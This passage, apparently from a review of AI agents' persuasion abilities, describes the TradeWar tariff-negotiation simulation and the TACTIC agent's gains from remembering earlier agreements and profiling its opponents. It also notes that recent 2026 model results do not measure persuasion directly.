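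Agents can also improve from experience without further training. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries negotiating tariffs and shares of one another's trade, then carries out the signed agreements and scores each country's economy. An agreement can be worth less than it seems. For example, if an exporter can ship 100 units and has promised 80 to each of two equally favoured customers, each receives 50. A very persuasive agent could therefore still do badly if it persuades others to sign such deals.

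An agent that Kong and colleagues prompted to reason step by step reached agreement 75 percent of the time, but its final economic score was only 57.1, compared with 68.8 for another agent, TACTIC. TACTIC records what earlier agreements delivered, keeps a profile of how trustworthy, predictable and willing to concede each opponent is, and checks that terms are feasible before it signs. Over 20 games its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that carried nothing over between games reached 65.2.

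About 8 points of TACTIC's final score thus seem to come from experience, both of the world, such as which exporters run out of goods, and of particular opponents. Experience of opponents might well help an agent persuade them, because the agent would know who is open to which proposal, but it would be of little use with strangers. TACTIC's better economic scores also don't show whether it changed more minds or just proposed deals that worked.

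### The newest models

Results for models from the second half of 2026 leave the question open because they don't measure persuasion directly. The Elo ratings in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* combine the effects of offers and messages. Ni and colleagues tested whether GPT-6 Sol could predict Diplomacy players' orders, but not whether it could change them.
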